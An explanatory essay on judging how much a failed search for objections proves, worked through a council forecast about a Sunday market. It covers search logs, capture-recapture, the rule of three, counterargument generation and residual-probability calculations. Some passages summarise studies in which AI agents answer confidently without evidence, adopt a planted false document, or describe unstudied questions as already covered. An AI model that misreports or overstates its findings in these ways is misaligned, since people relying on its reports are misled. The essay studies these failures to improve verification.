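| Every query, copied exactly | Nine queries, pasted into an appendix |
| Limits on date, language or type of work, with reasons | 1985 onwards; English and French, the languages she reads |
| Citation searching | Everything that cites the three closest studies, and everything they cite |
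| People she asked | The neighbouring town's market manager, who did not reply |
| Date of the last search | 5 March |
| Records returned, and how many remained without duplicates | 812, then 640 |
| Items she read in full | 40 |

The exact queries are the most important part of the log, because they let a councillor notice that "blue laws" is missing from the search terms. PRISMA-S also recommends reporting whether anyone reviewed the queries before the search. Even an informal review is worthwhile, since a misspelt term can return nothing, and that can look like an absence of objections. If an AI agent did the searching, the log should also give the model's name and version, the full prompt and the queries the agent ran.

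### Estimate what the search missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works for documents. Suppose Ines finds 12 published items that criticise Sunday trading on economic grounds. Her deputy Marek searches separately, without seeing her list, and finds 10, of which six are also on hers. The estimated total is

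N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the overlap. Ines had found six of Marek's ten, which suggests that her search catches about 60% of what is there, and 12 is 60% of 20. Together they have seen 16 different items, so about four remain unseen.

When the overlap is this small, a corrected version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, is safer. Here it gives about 19, with a 95% range that reaches 25.

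Ines and Marek have to count every critical item, including minor objections and those that fail. If they counted only serious objections and found none, the formula would divide zero by zero. They estimate that they covered about 80% of the critical literature. If someone had published a serious objection, and it was as easy to find as the others, they had about an 80% chance of finding it.

The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent. If both find the easy items and miss the hard ones, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. This happened with the 11 papers on video summaries. One agent, SPAR, found eight of them, and another, PaSa, found seven, all of which SPAR had also found. The formula gives 8 × 7 / 7 = 8, which is three too few. Both agents searched the same index and followed the same citation links. Marek should therefore use different databases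 from Ines, and preferably search in another language.

Repeating a search doesn't help if every repeat has the same fault. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe Munin, an AI research assistant that answers questions from a group's own collection of papers. They measured the share of claims in its answers that were supported by passages it retrieved, and compared this with a simpler system. Three runs on two language models showed no difference, but the logs for all three left out the passages from two stages of retrieval. With complete logs, Munin's share was about twice the simpler system's.

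Ines can also check the 600 of her 640 records that she discarded after reading only their titles and abstracts. Suppose she draws 100 of these at random, reads them in full and finds no objection. If a fraction *p* of the discarded records contained objections, a random sample of *n* would miss them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So when a sample of *n* contains no objections, you can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three".

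For Ines the bound is 3%, which still allows up to 18 objections among the 600. If the pile held one, her sample had only a one-in-six chance of including it. So the sample can show that she didn't sift carelessly, but she could still have thrown away a serious objection.

She will learn more if she samples the doubtful discarded papers separately from the rest. Pan and colleagues had AI judges grade candidate papers as mismatches, partial matches or full matches, then asked three experts to regrade 150 of each. The experts found one full match among the 150 mismatches and 12 among the 150 partial matches.

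The rule of three also helps check perfect scores. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) describes a system that declined all 12 test questions that its documents could not answer. The rule gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 3/12, or 25%, though the exact bound is 22% because the rule is rough for small samples. A system that wrongly answered one such question in five would still decline all 12 about 7% of the time.

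### If an AI agent does the searching

An agent can read far more than Ines can and still miss every relevant paper. On 20 of Pan and colleagues' 1,111 queries (1.8%), none of the three specialised agents found a relevant paper, although each looked at hundreds of candidates. Each agent's own failure rate is at least that high, because the 1.8% counts only the queries on which all three failed.

The failures were more common on queries for papers that report a particular comparison, which are the queries most like a search for objections. One query asked for papers reporting that autonomous robots outperform robots controlled remotely by humans. Nine papers reported that result, but the agents returned related papers that did not make the comparison. All three agents failed on 7 of the 170 comparison queries and on 2 of the 302 queries about methods.

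Every one of these queries had at least five relevant papers, so an agent had several chances to find one. An objection that appears in only one paper is easier to miss, and an agent's average recall, the share of relevant papers it finds, is a better guide to its chance of finding that paper. Recall varies a lot with the task. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited, and the best of three newer agents tested later found 25%. In *AutoResearchBench*, Xiong, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked agents to identify one paper from deliberately vague clues taken from its full text, and the best model succeeded 9% of the time. Those clues were harder to work from than most real queries, but an objection can also be in an appendix that the abstract doesn't mention.

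#### When the paper does not exist

Ordinary search tools return their closest matches even when nothing in the index answers the query. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do in that situation. They removed from a Wikipedia index the passages that answered 557 general-knowledge questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 replied "unknown" to at most 2.3% of the questions, answered 28–42% correctly from memory, and gave wrong or hedged answers to another 35–53%.

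When the researchers changed the tool to report that it had found nothing reliable, the two models still replied "unknown" less than 5% of the time. Telling the models in the prompt to reply "unknown" when the evidence was missing raised the figure to 11–21%. Smaller models reacted differently, and Qwen3-32B gave up almost every time the tool reported a miss.

Fischer and colleagues got much better results from Munin, whose reading component has to quote a supporting sentence or decline to answer. They asked it about 100 papers that did not exist. With two of the three language models they tried, it declined 98 and 100 times. With the third, it declined at least 72 times, and most of the other runs ended without an answer. It never cited a paper from its collection as the invented one. When they removed the source papers for questions Munin had answered correctly, it declined 80–89% of those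 questions.

These were questions about specific facts and papers, so the rates may not carry over to a search for objections. The remedy probably still applies, so Ines can require a quotation and a reference for every objection the agent reports. She should also avoid asking "Who refuted this?", which assumes that somebody did. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Intent to Evidence* that strong agents can sometimes detect a false premise, but the best of the 16 systems they evaluated averaged only 19.9% across the whole test.

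#### When the agent stops too soon

*DRNoise* (2026) describes 100 tasks in which agents had to work out an answer from scattered records. In one task, they had to identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Agents could work out the answer from the records in two separate ways, but no single document stated it. The researchers then added one short trade review that named the wrong supplier. Across the 100 tasks, adding one such document cut the accuracy of four strong models from 82–96% to 1–26%. Agents that adopted the false answer had searched less and seen fewer of the records. Telling agents to verify their answers helped, but did not fully restore their accuracy.

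An agent looking for objections may also stop searching when it finds a review article stating that "no serious criticism of this result has appeared." The statement is short and answers the question directly, but it may be ten years old. Ines should tell the agent to treat the statement as another claim to check, and look in the log to see whether the agent kept searching after finding it.

#### When the agent misreports what it found

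Even after a good search, an agent may describe the result badly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested six leading systems on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers on language models. The papers had come out after the models' training, and he kept them out of the search results, so the right answer to "Has this been studied?" was no. When he asked for a yes or no, the systems answered correctly for 78–100% of the questions, but their ordinary answers plainly said that the question hadn't been studied for only 8–70%. GPT-6-Astra had the widest gap, with 98% correct judgements and 8% plain answers. Most of the unclear answers said that the question was open but described earlier work as having already covered most of it.

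The systems also exaggerated what individual papers had done. They described a cited paper as answering or nearly answering the question 43 times, and were wrong 34 times. When Zyskind asked the systems to check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34. But when they were given a paper that did answer the question, they said plainly that the question had been studied 88–100% of the time.

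Zyskind studied research questions, mostly in machine learning, and used AI models to label the answers. If the same habit affects searches for objections, an agent that finds no paper raising an objection will tend to report that result unclearly. It might write that critics have "largely" raised the objection Ines has in mind, when the closest paper raises a different one.

To copy his correction, you can ask for a yes or no on the same evidence in a fresh session, then have the model check each cited paper separately, and build the report from those results. This raised GPT-6-Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Only telling the systems to open with their judgement raised the average much less, from 52% to 63%, in a version of the test where all six read the same papers.

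### Why a complete search can still mislead

Even if Ines had read every relevant publication in every language, she could still miss a serious objection, because some are never published. Referees' reports are usually confidential. A researcher who fails to reproduce a result may move on without writing it up, and a company that finds a fault in its own product has reasons not to disclose it. PRISMA-S has items for study registries, which list studies that may never have led to a paper, and for contacting people directly. In Ines's case, the market manager in the next town may know more than she could find in any journal.

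Other objections are in print, but in another field and under another name. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 lead authors of computer science papers which earlier papers had helped their projects, or could have. The useful papers were no more similar to the research question than related papers that the authors had rejected. Search engines rank by similarity, and the best one put only 48% of the useful papers in its top 20. Agents that could search repeatedly did no better, at 42%. Kim and colleagues were looking for helpful papers, but an objection from another field will probably be just as hard to find, for the same reason. Asking someone from that field may work better than searching again.

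Finally, there may be no published objection because nobody has tested the claim, as with the drug whose side effects no one has studied. "I found no published objection" would be true whether 30 studies had tested Ines's claim or none had, so she should tell the council how many of the 40 items she read tested it, even if only two did.

### Combine the search with an attempt of your own

The table shows what a writer can report after searching the literature and trying to construct an objection, assuming that any objection in the table holds up when examined.

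| | You could not construct a serious objection | You constructed one |
|---|---|---|
| **You found none in the literature** | "I found none in these sources and could not construct one." This is the strongest null report available from the two methods, but it falls short of "none exists". | No null report. Present the objection as your own, say that you found no published version, and ask a specialist whether it has another name. |
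| **You found one in the literature** | No null report. Cite the objection and weaken or withdraw the claim. Trust your other construction nulls less, since you failed to think of this one. | No null report. If the two objections are the same, read the published replies before deciding how far to weaken the claim. If they differ, the claim has to answer both. |

The top-left cell is worth more when the two attempts are independent. If Ines reads 40 papers about Sunday trading first, she will tend to think of the objections they discuss, so she should try to construct her own before reading, or ask Marek to do it.

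## Try to construct an objection yourself

Before reading anything on the subject, Ines spends an afternoon trying to think of a serious objection to moving the market, and comes up with nothing. Her failure is only weak evidence that no serious objection exists, because people usually stop long before they run out of objections they could have thought of. The result would be worth reporting if she searched more systematically and recorded how she did it.

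### A first failure says little

Perkins (2019), in *Learning to reason*, describes an experiment in which 20 high-school students each considered a policy question chosen because it has substantial arguments on both sides. They gave a quick answer and then listed their thoughts. They used about ten of their 15 minutes, and all but one said they had enough time. On average, they produced 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other.

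An interviewer then gave the students a series of prompts, including requests for a set number of further arguments. The prompts contained no information about the question, yet the students added an average of 4.9 arguments for the other side, seven times as many as they had thought of alone.

When the students picked the two strongest arguments for the other side, an average of 1.55 of the two were ones they had produced to meet the quota. For their own side the average was only 0.38, so they had mostly thought of their best supporting arguments without the quota. Even so, only three of the 20 students changed their position. Of the other 17, four became more confident and one became less confident.

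Simply asking for more reasons helps less. Perkins had another 20 students write about one question, then asked them to give as many reasons as possible, on both sides, for a second question. The average number of arguments for the other side rose from 0.8 to 2.0. Some of these students may have been short of time, which would make the request look less useful than it is. Still, Ines will probably find more objections by working through specific prompts than by telling herself to consider the other side.

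Intelligent people need prompting too. In the first experiment, students with higher scores on a short intelligence test thought of more arguments for their own side (correlation 0.53) but not for the other (−0.18). Perkins found the same pattern among 99 college and graduate students, but not among 36 high school students. After two semesters of debate classes, in which students have to argue either side, the average number of arguments they gave against their own view was still 0.5. A four-week course that made students practise arguing against themselves raised the average from 1.2 to 2.3.

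These experiments counted arguments, many of which would not be serious objections. There would also be less to find if a claim had few good arguments against it. But the students who stopped at 0.7 had missed arguments they were able to construct, and most of them thought they had taken long enough.

### How to search harder

Ines should start by writing out her argument in numbered steps:

1. Average takings per stall in the neighbouring town rose by 12% in the year after its market moved to Sunday.
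2. The move caused the rise.
3. Our town has similar shoppers and similar stalls.
4. So moving our market to Sunday will raise takings here.

She then asks how each premise could be false. For the first, she might wonder where the 12% came from. If it came from a survey, perhaps only the successful stallholders answered. The parking charges are a possible objection to the second premise. For the third, she could check whether the other town gets coach parties at weekends.

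The inference needs to be tested separately from the premises. Ines supposes that the first three steps are true and the fourth is false, and tries to explain how that could happen. Perhaps no other market nearby traded on Sundays when the neighbouring town moved its market. Now one does, so the two towns would be competing for the same shoppers. She would not have found this objection by checking the premises, because it is consistent with all three. To see how much it matters, she can survey shoppers to find out how many go to both markets.

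Next she looks for counterexamples, such as Sunday markets that did badly. Perkins notes from earlier research that people often overlook counterexamples that are common knowledge, and suggests that they might remember some if they asked themselves for them. Ines may recall that the council held a Christmas market on a Sunday three years ago and hardly anyone came. She already knew this but had thought of it as a Christmas event rather than a Sunday market.

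She can also imagine what a particular opponent would say, which is easier than imagining the objections of a critic in general. She knows how Councillor Boyd, a retired accountant, thinks, and he would ask whether the 12% allows for inflation. If prices rose by 3% that year, the real gain is about 9% and her claim holds in a slightly weaker form, but if they rose by 12%, there was no real gain. Ines should write out his objection as he would put it and, if she can, show it to him.

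After a day or two she should start again without looking at her notes. This time she could imagine that the market has moved and takings have fallen, then work backwards to what might have caused the fall. A language model can start afresh more completely, in a new session that contains nothing from the last one. But a second attempt by the same person or model tends to have the same blind spots, so a second failure to find an objection usually adds less evidence than the first.

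For that reason, at least one attempt should come from somebody who knows different things. Marek works in the same office as Ines and reads the same reports. Hal, who runs the fish stall, knows that his wholesaler does not deliver at weekends, so on a Sunday he would be selling Friday's fish. This objection is probably minor because it affects only one stall, but neither clerk could have constructed it. Ines should give Hal the claim and the argument without her own list of objections, so that he does not simply comment on hers.

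### Why failing makes people more certain

Looking for an objection and failing to find one can also make you more certain of a claim. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on how certain people are of their attitudes, describes an experiment by Derek Rucker and Richard Petty (2004) with people whom an advertisement had persuaded. Those who had deliberately looked for faults in the message were more certain of their new opinion than those who had considered only its good points. The review's explanation is that the evidence seems more impressive if you look for faults and are persuaded anyway.

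Trying hard to find an objection and failing can justify some extra certainty. But a person who has just done this knows how hard she tried, which is a poor guide to how likely she was to find an objection if one existed. Perkins's students tried for ten minutes and missed most of what they could have found.

An experiment by Zakary Tormala and Petty (2002), in the same review, shows that people can become more certain without searching any better for objections. They had everyone argue against the same message, but told some people that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Nobody was persuaded, but those who believed they had resisted strong arguments were more certain of their original opinion. Ines should therefore be wary of the confidence she feels after out-arguing an imaginary Councillor Boyd, because she wrote his arguments herself.

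The review also reports that people who are more certain of an attitude typically give less thought to new information about it. So a weak first attempt at an objection could leave Ines overconfident and less inclined to try again.

#### When objections are hard to think of

Difficulty can mislead people in a similar way. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), asked 56 students to read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They told some of them which side had won and asked them to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. The students then estimated the probability of that other outcome. The average estimate was 45% among those asked for two ways and 24% among those asked for ten, who managed about seven. Students who had not been told the result and listed nothing gave 55%.

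In a second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely they would have thought the actual result if nobody had told them who won.

| What the students did | Average probability of the actual result |
|---|---|
| Did not know the result, listed nothing | 48% |
| Knew the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the result, asked for two ways it could have gone differently | 54% |
| Knew the result, asked for ten | 68% |

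The students asked for ten ways the war could have gone differently rated the task much harder than those asked for two, with a median of 6 against 3 on a seven-point scale. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that there were few such ways.

*Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports that explanation. People who listed 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently also saw the actual result as more predictable. The effect disappeared when they attributed the difficulty of listing alternatives to their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, contracting the brow muscles while considering other outcomes made people rate the known result as more likely, even though frowning gave them no new argument for any outcome.

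All these experiments concern past events, and they come from overlapping groups of researchers. The two on the Gurkha war were small, and journals have since retracted several of Sanna's other papers. I would want an independent replication before relying much on the size of the effect.

Perkins found that a quota brings out better arguments, and Sanna and colleagues found that a large one backfires. Both can be true because the studies measured different things. A quota can improve the list of objections while the strain of meeting it makes the claim feel safer. If Ines sets herself a target of ten objections and gives up at seven, she should judge the claim by the seven she wrote down. Her struggle to find an eighth may only mean that she knows little about markets.

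### Errors planted in 30 papers

Ines can't tell how many objections she missed, but a tester who plants errors in a paper can count how many a reviewer misses. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, 15 on astrophysics and 15 on machine learning. Some errors were in the mathematics, some were in the numbers, and some misreported what a cited paper had found. The rest, which they called general, ranged from typing mistakes to contradictions between the methods and the results.

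Each type of error came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. One blatant numerical error changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in the abstract but nowhere else in the paper. Most altered copies contained four errors, one of each type, and the reviewers also read a clean copy of each paper.

Twelve AI reviewers looked for the errors, though one read only the astrophysics papers. A panel of three language models then decided whether each review had identified each error. For one paper, a human checked 132 of these decisions without seeing the panel's answers, and agreed with 127.

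Two of the reviewers were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 with the same tools. Both could run Python and a symbolic mathematics program, and fetch papers from an online archive. One received a single sentence telling it to write a referee's report, and the other received almost 6,000 words on what to check and how. The longer prompt raised the detection rate from 28.8% to 61.0% on the astrophysics papers and from 34.4% to 73.3% on the machine-learning papers.

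Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the kinds of error to look for, with a brief example of each, but gave no detailed method. The table shows what the agent found in the astrophysics papers with each prompt.

| Type of error | One sentence | 471 words | About 6,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 42.2% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 19.0% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| General | 44.4% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
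| Citations | 8.9% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| All types | 28.8% | 53.1% | 61.0% |

The 471-word prompt achieved about three-quarters of the improvement. Before her own search, Ines could similarly list the kinds of fault her claim might have, and even a short list is likely to help. It could include wrong figures, a rival cause, a difference between the towns, and a change since the other market moved.

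But a list has drawbacks. On the clean astrophysics papers, 16.7% of the criticisms the agent made with the 471-word prompt were clearly false, compared with 7.4% for the single sentence and 3.5% for the long instructions. The agent also found fewer general errors than with the single sentence, though it found slightly more on the machine-learning papers. Ines should therefore make one attempt with the list and another without it.

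### A null covers only the flaws the search could catch

Suppose the agent with the long instructions reads an astrophysics paper and reports no errors. If the paper contained a numerical error like the planted ones, the agent would probably have found it, since it caught 91% of those. But it missed nearly three-quarters of the citation errors, so its report is only weak evidence that the paper describes its sources correctly. This difference isn't visible in the overall rate of 61%. A null report should include the kinds of flaw the search covered and, if possible, how well it covered each.

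The agent did badly on citations partly because, according to its logs, it never opened the cited papers, though it could have fetched them. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, has to retrieve the papers behind the claims it checks, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. In machine learning, the agent caught 60.0% without opening any sources and Skepthical caught 53.3%, a difference that could be chance. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models are familiar enough with that literature to recognise many false claims from memory. Ines can also spot false claims about her own town from memory, but she needs to look things up for a town she has never visited.

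Ines still has to choose which claims to check against their sources. Skepthical selects at most ten important claims about other papers, then up to three more that look suspicious. When it missed a citation error, it had usually not selected the claim, and its check on numbers usually missed errors for the same reason. In astrophysics, its reviews caught 31 mathematical errors. Its specialised mathematics check found only seven of them, and models reading the whole paper found most of the others. So after going through her argument step by step, Ines should also read the memo from beginning to end.

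How obvious a flaw looks is an unreliable guide to whether a reviewer will find it. Ten of the reviewers found more than a handful of errors in the astrophysics papers. Together they caught 53.5% of the subtle general errors, such as "affect" for "effect", but only 41.0% of the clear ones, such as a method that contradicts the results. They caught just 24.3% of the blatant citation errors, some of which reversed what the cited paper had concluded. Many of the planted errors would not be serious objections at all, so a rate that averages over all of them may be a poor estimate of the chance of catching one that is. (Other tests of AI reviewers use different kinds of flaw and get different rates.)

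A second reviewer helps most if it catches what the first one misses. Skepthical and the agent with the long instructions were among the best reviewers of the astrophysics papers, yet the errors they caught had a correlation of only 0.27. For errors in citations and numbers, the correlation was about 0.04, so whether one reviewer caught an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. Reviewers that shared the long instructions were more alike. The correlation was 0.48 between the agent and a group of models that each read the paper in a single pass. This is a reason for Ines to ask Hal and to let him look for objections in his own way.

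### Report effort from a record

A null report might read, "An AI agent with access to Python, a symbolic mathematics program and the published literature found no serious flaw." That sentence would be equally accurate for both versions of Claude Code, although one caught twice as many errors as the other. The reader needs to know what the agent did, and the sentence only lists what it could have used.

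The logs of the astrophysics runs show that the agent wrote and ran 21 Python scripts of more than one line when given the long instructions, but none when given the single sentence, when it only read each paper and replied. It didn't use the symbolic mathematics program in either case, even though the long instructions encouraged it. Anyone reporting that an agent found no serious objection should therefore use the log to describe its work, because the prompt and the list of available tools don't show which checks it ran.

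Time is worth recording, but it is a poor measure of thoroughness. The agent typically spent 8.7 minutes on an astrophysics paper with the long instructions and 1.4 minutes with the one-sentence prompt. GPT-5.5, given the one-sentence prompt and no tools, caught 60.5% of the errors in those papers in a single pass, almost exactly the share the agent caught with the long instructions. Such passes took about a minute on average across the three models that Zubeldia and colleagues tried.

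People don't produce logs automatically, so Ines has to write hers as she works. If she waits until the end, she will be relying on her memory of how hard she tried, and by then she may already feel more certain than she should. The record should cover:

- Each attempt, with its date, who made it and what that person had already seen. "Two by me, on 26 February and 2 March, the second without my notes. One by Hal on 3 March, who saw the argument but not my objections."
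- The angles tried, including the premises and inferences attacked, the counterexamples sought and the opponents imagined. "All three premises and the step to the conclusion; Sunday markets that failed; Councillor Boyd."
- The time spent on each attempt. "Three hours, one hour and 20 minutes."
- The tools and sources used, as opposed to those that were available. "The neighbouring town's takings in a spreadsheet, which I recalculated. I had its parking records but did not open them." For an AI agent, give the model and prompt, as for a literature search, and add the checks that appear in its log.
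- What nobody tried, with the reason. "I did not ask shoppers whether they would come on a Sunday, because there was no time before the meeting. Nobody with experience of running a Sunday market has looked at the argument."

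## Work out how much a failed search shows

Ines's recorded searches found no serious objection to her forecast that a Sunday market will raise takings. The council wants to know the residual probability, which is the chance that a serious objection exists anyway. This probability depends on how likely a serious objection was before she searched, and on her detection and false-alarm rates.

### The calculation

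Suppose the council looks back at 100 forecasts like hers and finds that 30 had a serious objection. Before she searches, the probability that hers has one is about 30%. If her search detects 60% of serious objections, it would catch 18 of those 30 and miss 12. Suppose also that she never reports an objection that doesn't hold. She would write a null report for the 12 forecasts whose objections she missed and for all 70 that had none. Twelve of those 82 forecasts would have a serious objection, so a null report from her leaves a residual probability of about 15%.

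With *p* for the prior probability, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

residual probability = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The term p(1 − d) is the chance that a serious objection exists and the search misses it. The term (1 − p)(1 − f) is the chance that none exists and the search turns up none. For Ines, the chance that a serious objection exists despite the failed search is 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.12 / 0.82, or about 15%.

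Occasional false alarms make little difference. If Ines raised false alarms for 10% of sound forecasts, the chance that a forecast was flawed after a null report would be 16%. But if she raised them for 60% of sound forecasts, that chance would stay at 30%, because she would be just as likely to write a null report for a flawed forecast as for a sound one.

Councillors who disagree with Ines's prior can still use her search. A null report multiplies the odds of a serious objection, p/(1 − p), by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.4 here. Ines's odds of 30 to 70 become 12 to 70. If a councillor started with odds of 50 to 50, they would become 20 to 50, a probability of 29%.

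A serious objection may weaken the case for the forecast without showing that the forecast is wrong, so a residual probability of 15% doesn't mean a 15% chance that takings will fail to rise.

### When several searches find nothing

If Marek and Hal also search and find nothing, the probability that a serious objection exists falls further. Suppose each of the three has a 60% detection rate and their misses are independent, meaning that one person's miss doesn't change the others' chances of missing. The probability that all three miss an existing objection is then 0.4³ = 0.064. Replacing 1 − *d* with 0.064 gives about a 3% probability that a serious objection exists.

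Now suppose that one serious objection in five is invisible to all three. Each still detects 60% of serious objections by catching three-quarters of the visible ones. The chance that all three miss a serious objection is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or about 0.21, and the residual probability is about 8%.

| Searches that found nothing | Residual probability if misses are independent | If one objection in five is invisible to every searcher |
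|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 6% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 8% |

The third search has only a 15% chance of catching an objection that the first two missed, because four-fifths of those objections are in a blind spot that all three searches share. Together, the three searches lower the probability of a serious objection about as much as 1.7 independent searches would. Adding more searches with the same blind spot would never lower it as much as two independent searches would.

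#### A shared fault in the search for a crashed aircraft

After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers listened for the sonar beacons on its flight recorders but heard nothing. A. H. Welsh thinks the search probably covered the crash site (*Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, 2014). Investigators later recovered a recorder with its beacon attached. The beacon gave no signal even on a fully charged battery, so the crash had probably damaged it.

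According to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), the search would very probably have found the beacons if they had worked. It had no chance of detecting beacons that had failed. Listening again would not have helped, and the search that eventually succeeded used a different technology. Welsh points out that its planners would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area because of the earlier search.

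The planners drew two maps of where the wreck might be. One allowed for the possibility that the beacons had failed, and the other assumed that they had. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of the second map. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), Stone and colleagues write that it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and of each location together. Ines can similarly estimate the probability that her whole method could not have worked. If she puts that at one in five, the right-hand column of the table shows the effect of repeating the method.

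#### Why three searchers may count as fewer

People with the same training tend to look for the same faults, and people with the same sources lack the same facts. If Ines and Marek both rely on council reports that leave out the closure of the car park, their two null reports are only slightly stronger evidence than one. A shared assumption has the same effect, because nobody checks the neighbouring town's 12% rise if everyone takes it for granted.

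Separate searches can still miss the same error if they use the same model. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, applied three methods, all using Claude Opus 4.8, to the same economics problem. Two runs that had no access to each other's output produced the same unusual formula, and Koren takes this agreement as a reason for more confidence in it. The agreement gives some support, but a mistake that the model tends to make could appear in both runs. Koren also notes that a model cannot flag an error it does not detect.

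According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026), if the runs of a check are independent and each is wrong at most a third of the time, a majority of *N* runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). For 101 runs, that bound is about 0.4%. Lu warns that correlated calls to an AI judge do not meet the independence condition, so 101 agreeing verdicts from one model could all contain the same error.

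### Where the detection rate comes from

Ines's 60% was only an assumption. A detection rate can come from mathematics, from a test with planted errors, or from past cases.

#### Known mathematics

Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), A and B. To test this without recomputing the product, a checker can pick a random list *t* of zeros and ones and compare A(B*t*) with C*t*. If C is right, the two always match, so the false-alarm rate is zero.

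If C has one wrong entry, the error affects C*t* only when the corresponding number in *t* is 1, which happens half the time. If C has several wrong entries, some errors can cancel. But for any wrong entry, once the rest of *t* is fixed, at most one of the two possible values of the corresponding number lets C pass, so a wrong product passes one test with probability at most 1/2. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses this test, called Freivalds's check, as an example.

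A wrong product passes two tests with probability at most 1/4. If the chance that C is wrong was 30% before testing, it is at most 10% after two passes and at most 0.04% after ten. No kind of error is bound to escape every test, because the checker draws a fresh list each time and any wrong product has at least an even chance of failing each test.

#### Errors planted for human referees

Testers can measure referees' detection rates by planting errors, as Zubeldia and colleagues did for AI reviewers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had accepted and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed how many they found.

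*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to training in person, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had little effect, and a Cochrane review of ten studies also concludes that training may improve error detection only slightly.

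These averages imply that a referee has roughly a 25–33% chance of reporting any one major error. If there is a 30% chance that a paper has a single serious flaw, and the flaw would be about as hard to find as those errors, one referee's report of no serious flaw lowers that chance to about 23%. The same report from three independent referees would lower it to 13%.

A referee is more likely to find at least one flaw in a paper that has many. If she had an independent 30% chance of spotting each of nine errors, she would miss all nine only 4% of the time. Real referees probably missed all nine more often. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, whereas independent chances would produce about 1.4. This suggests that some referees found many of the errors and others found very few.

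The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected it identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. The detection rate *d* has to cover everyone who reviewed a flawed paper. Reviewers who did not reject the paper are more like the writers of null reports, but using only their rate would make *d* too low, because reviewers who miss errors are less likely to reject a paper.

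Referees in these studies may also have noticed more errors than they reported, since a referee who has found two reasons to reject a paper has little need to list more. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones authors make themselves.

#### Past cases

Past cases are more realistic than tests with planted errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. But many reporting deficiencies are not serious objections, so reviewers may catch a different share of the serious ones.

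Ines could use her own history. Suppose ten of her earlier forecasts turned out to have serious objections and her checks had caught four. Her estimated detection rate would be 40%, but with only ten cases the 95% range is 12% to 74%. If she starts with a 30% chance that a serious objection exists, a search that finds none would lower that chance to somewhere between 10% and 27%. The 40% estimate is probably too high, because her ten cases include only objections that somebody eventually discovered, and undiscovered ones are likely to be harder to find.

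### Decide in advance when to stop

Zhang and colleagues give a rule that lets someone checking a language model's claim keep adding checks and safely stop as soon as the results look good enough. She chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. For each check, she needs an upper limit, q̄, on the chance that a false claim would pass, allowing for her own mistakes in carrying out the check. Her evidence value starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. She accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of time.

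Suppose δ is 5%, so the value has to reach 20. With Freivalds's check, q̄ is 1/2, and each pass doubles the value. After five passes the value is 32, so she can accept. If she carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, q̄ rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Five passes then bring the value to only 19.9, so she needs a sixth.

The rule works because the evidence value of a false claim never rises on average. If the value is 8, the next check raises it to 8/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops it to zero, so the average after the check is at most 8. Because the value starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however the model adapts its answers and whenever the person stops.

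The 5% is the chance of accepting a false claim. The chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on how likely the claim was to be false before the checks. If 99% of a model's claims were false and each false claim had an even chance of passing each check, about three-quarters of the claims that passed five checks would be false.

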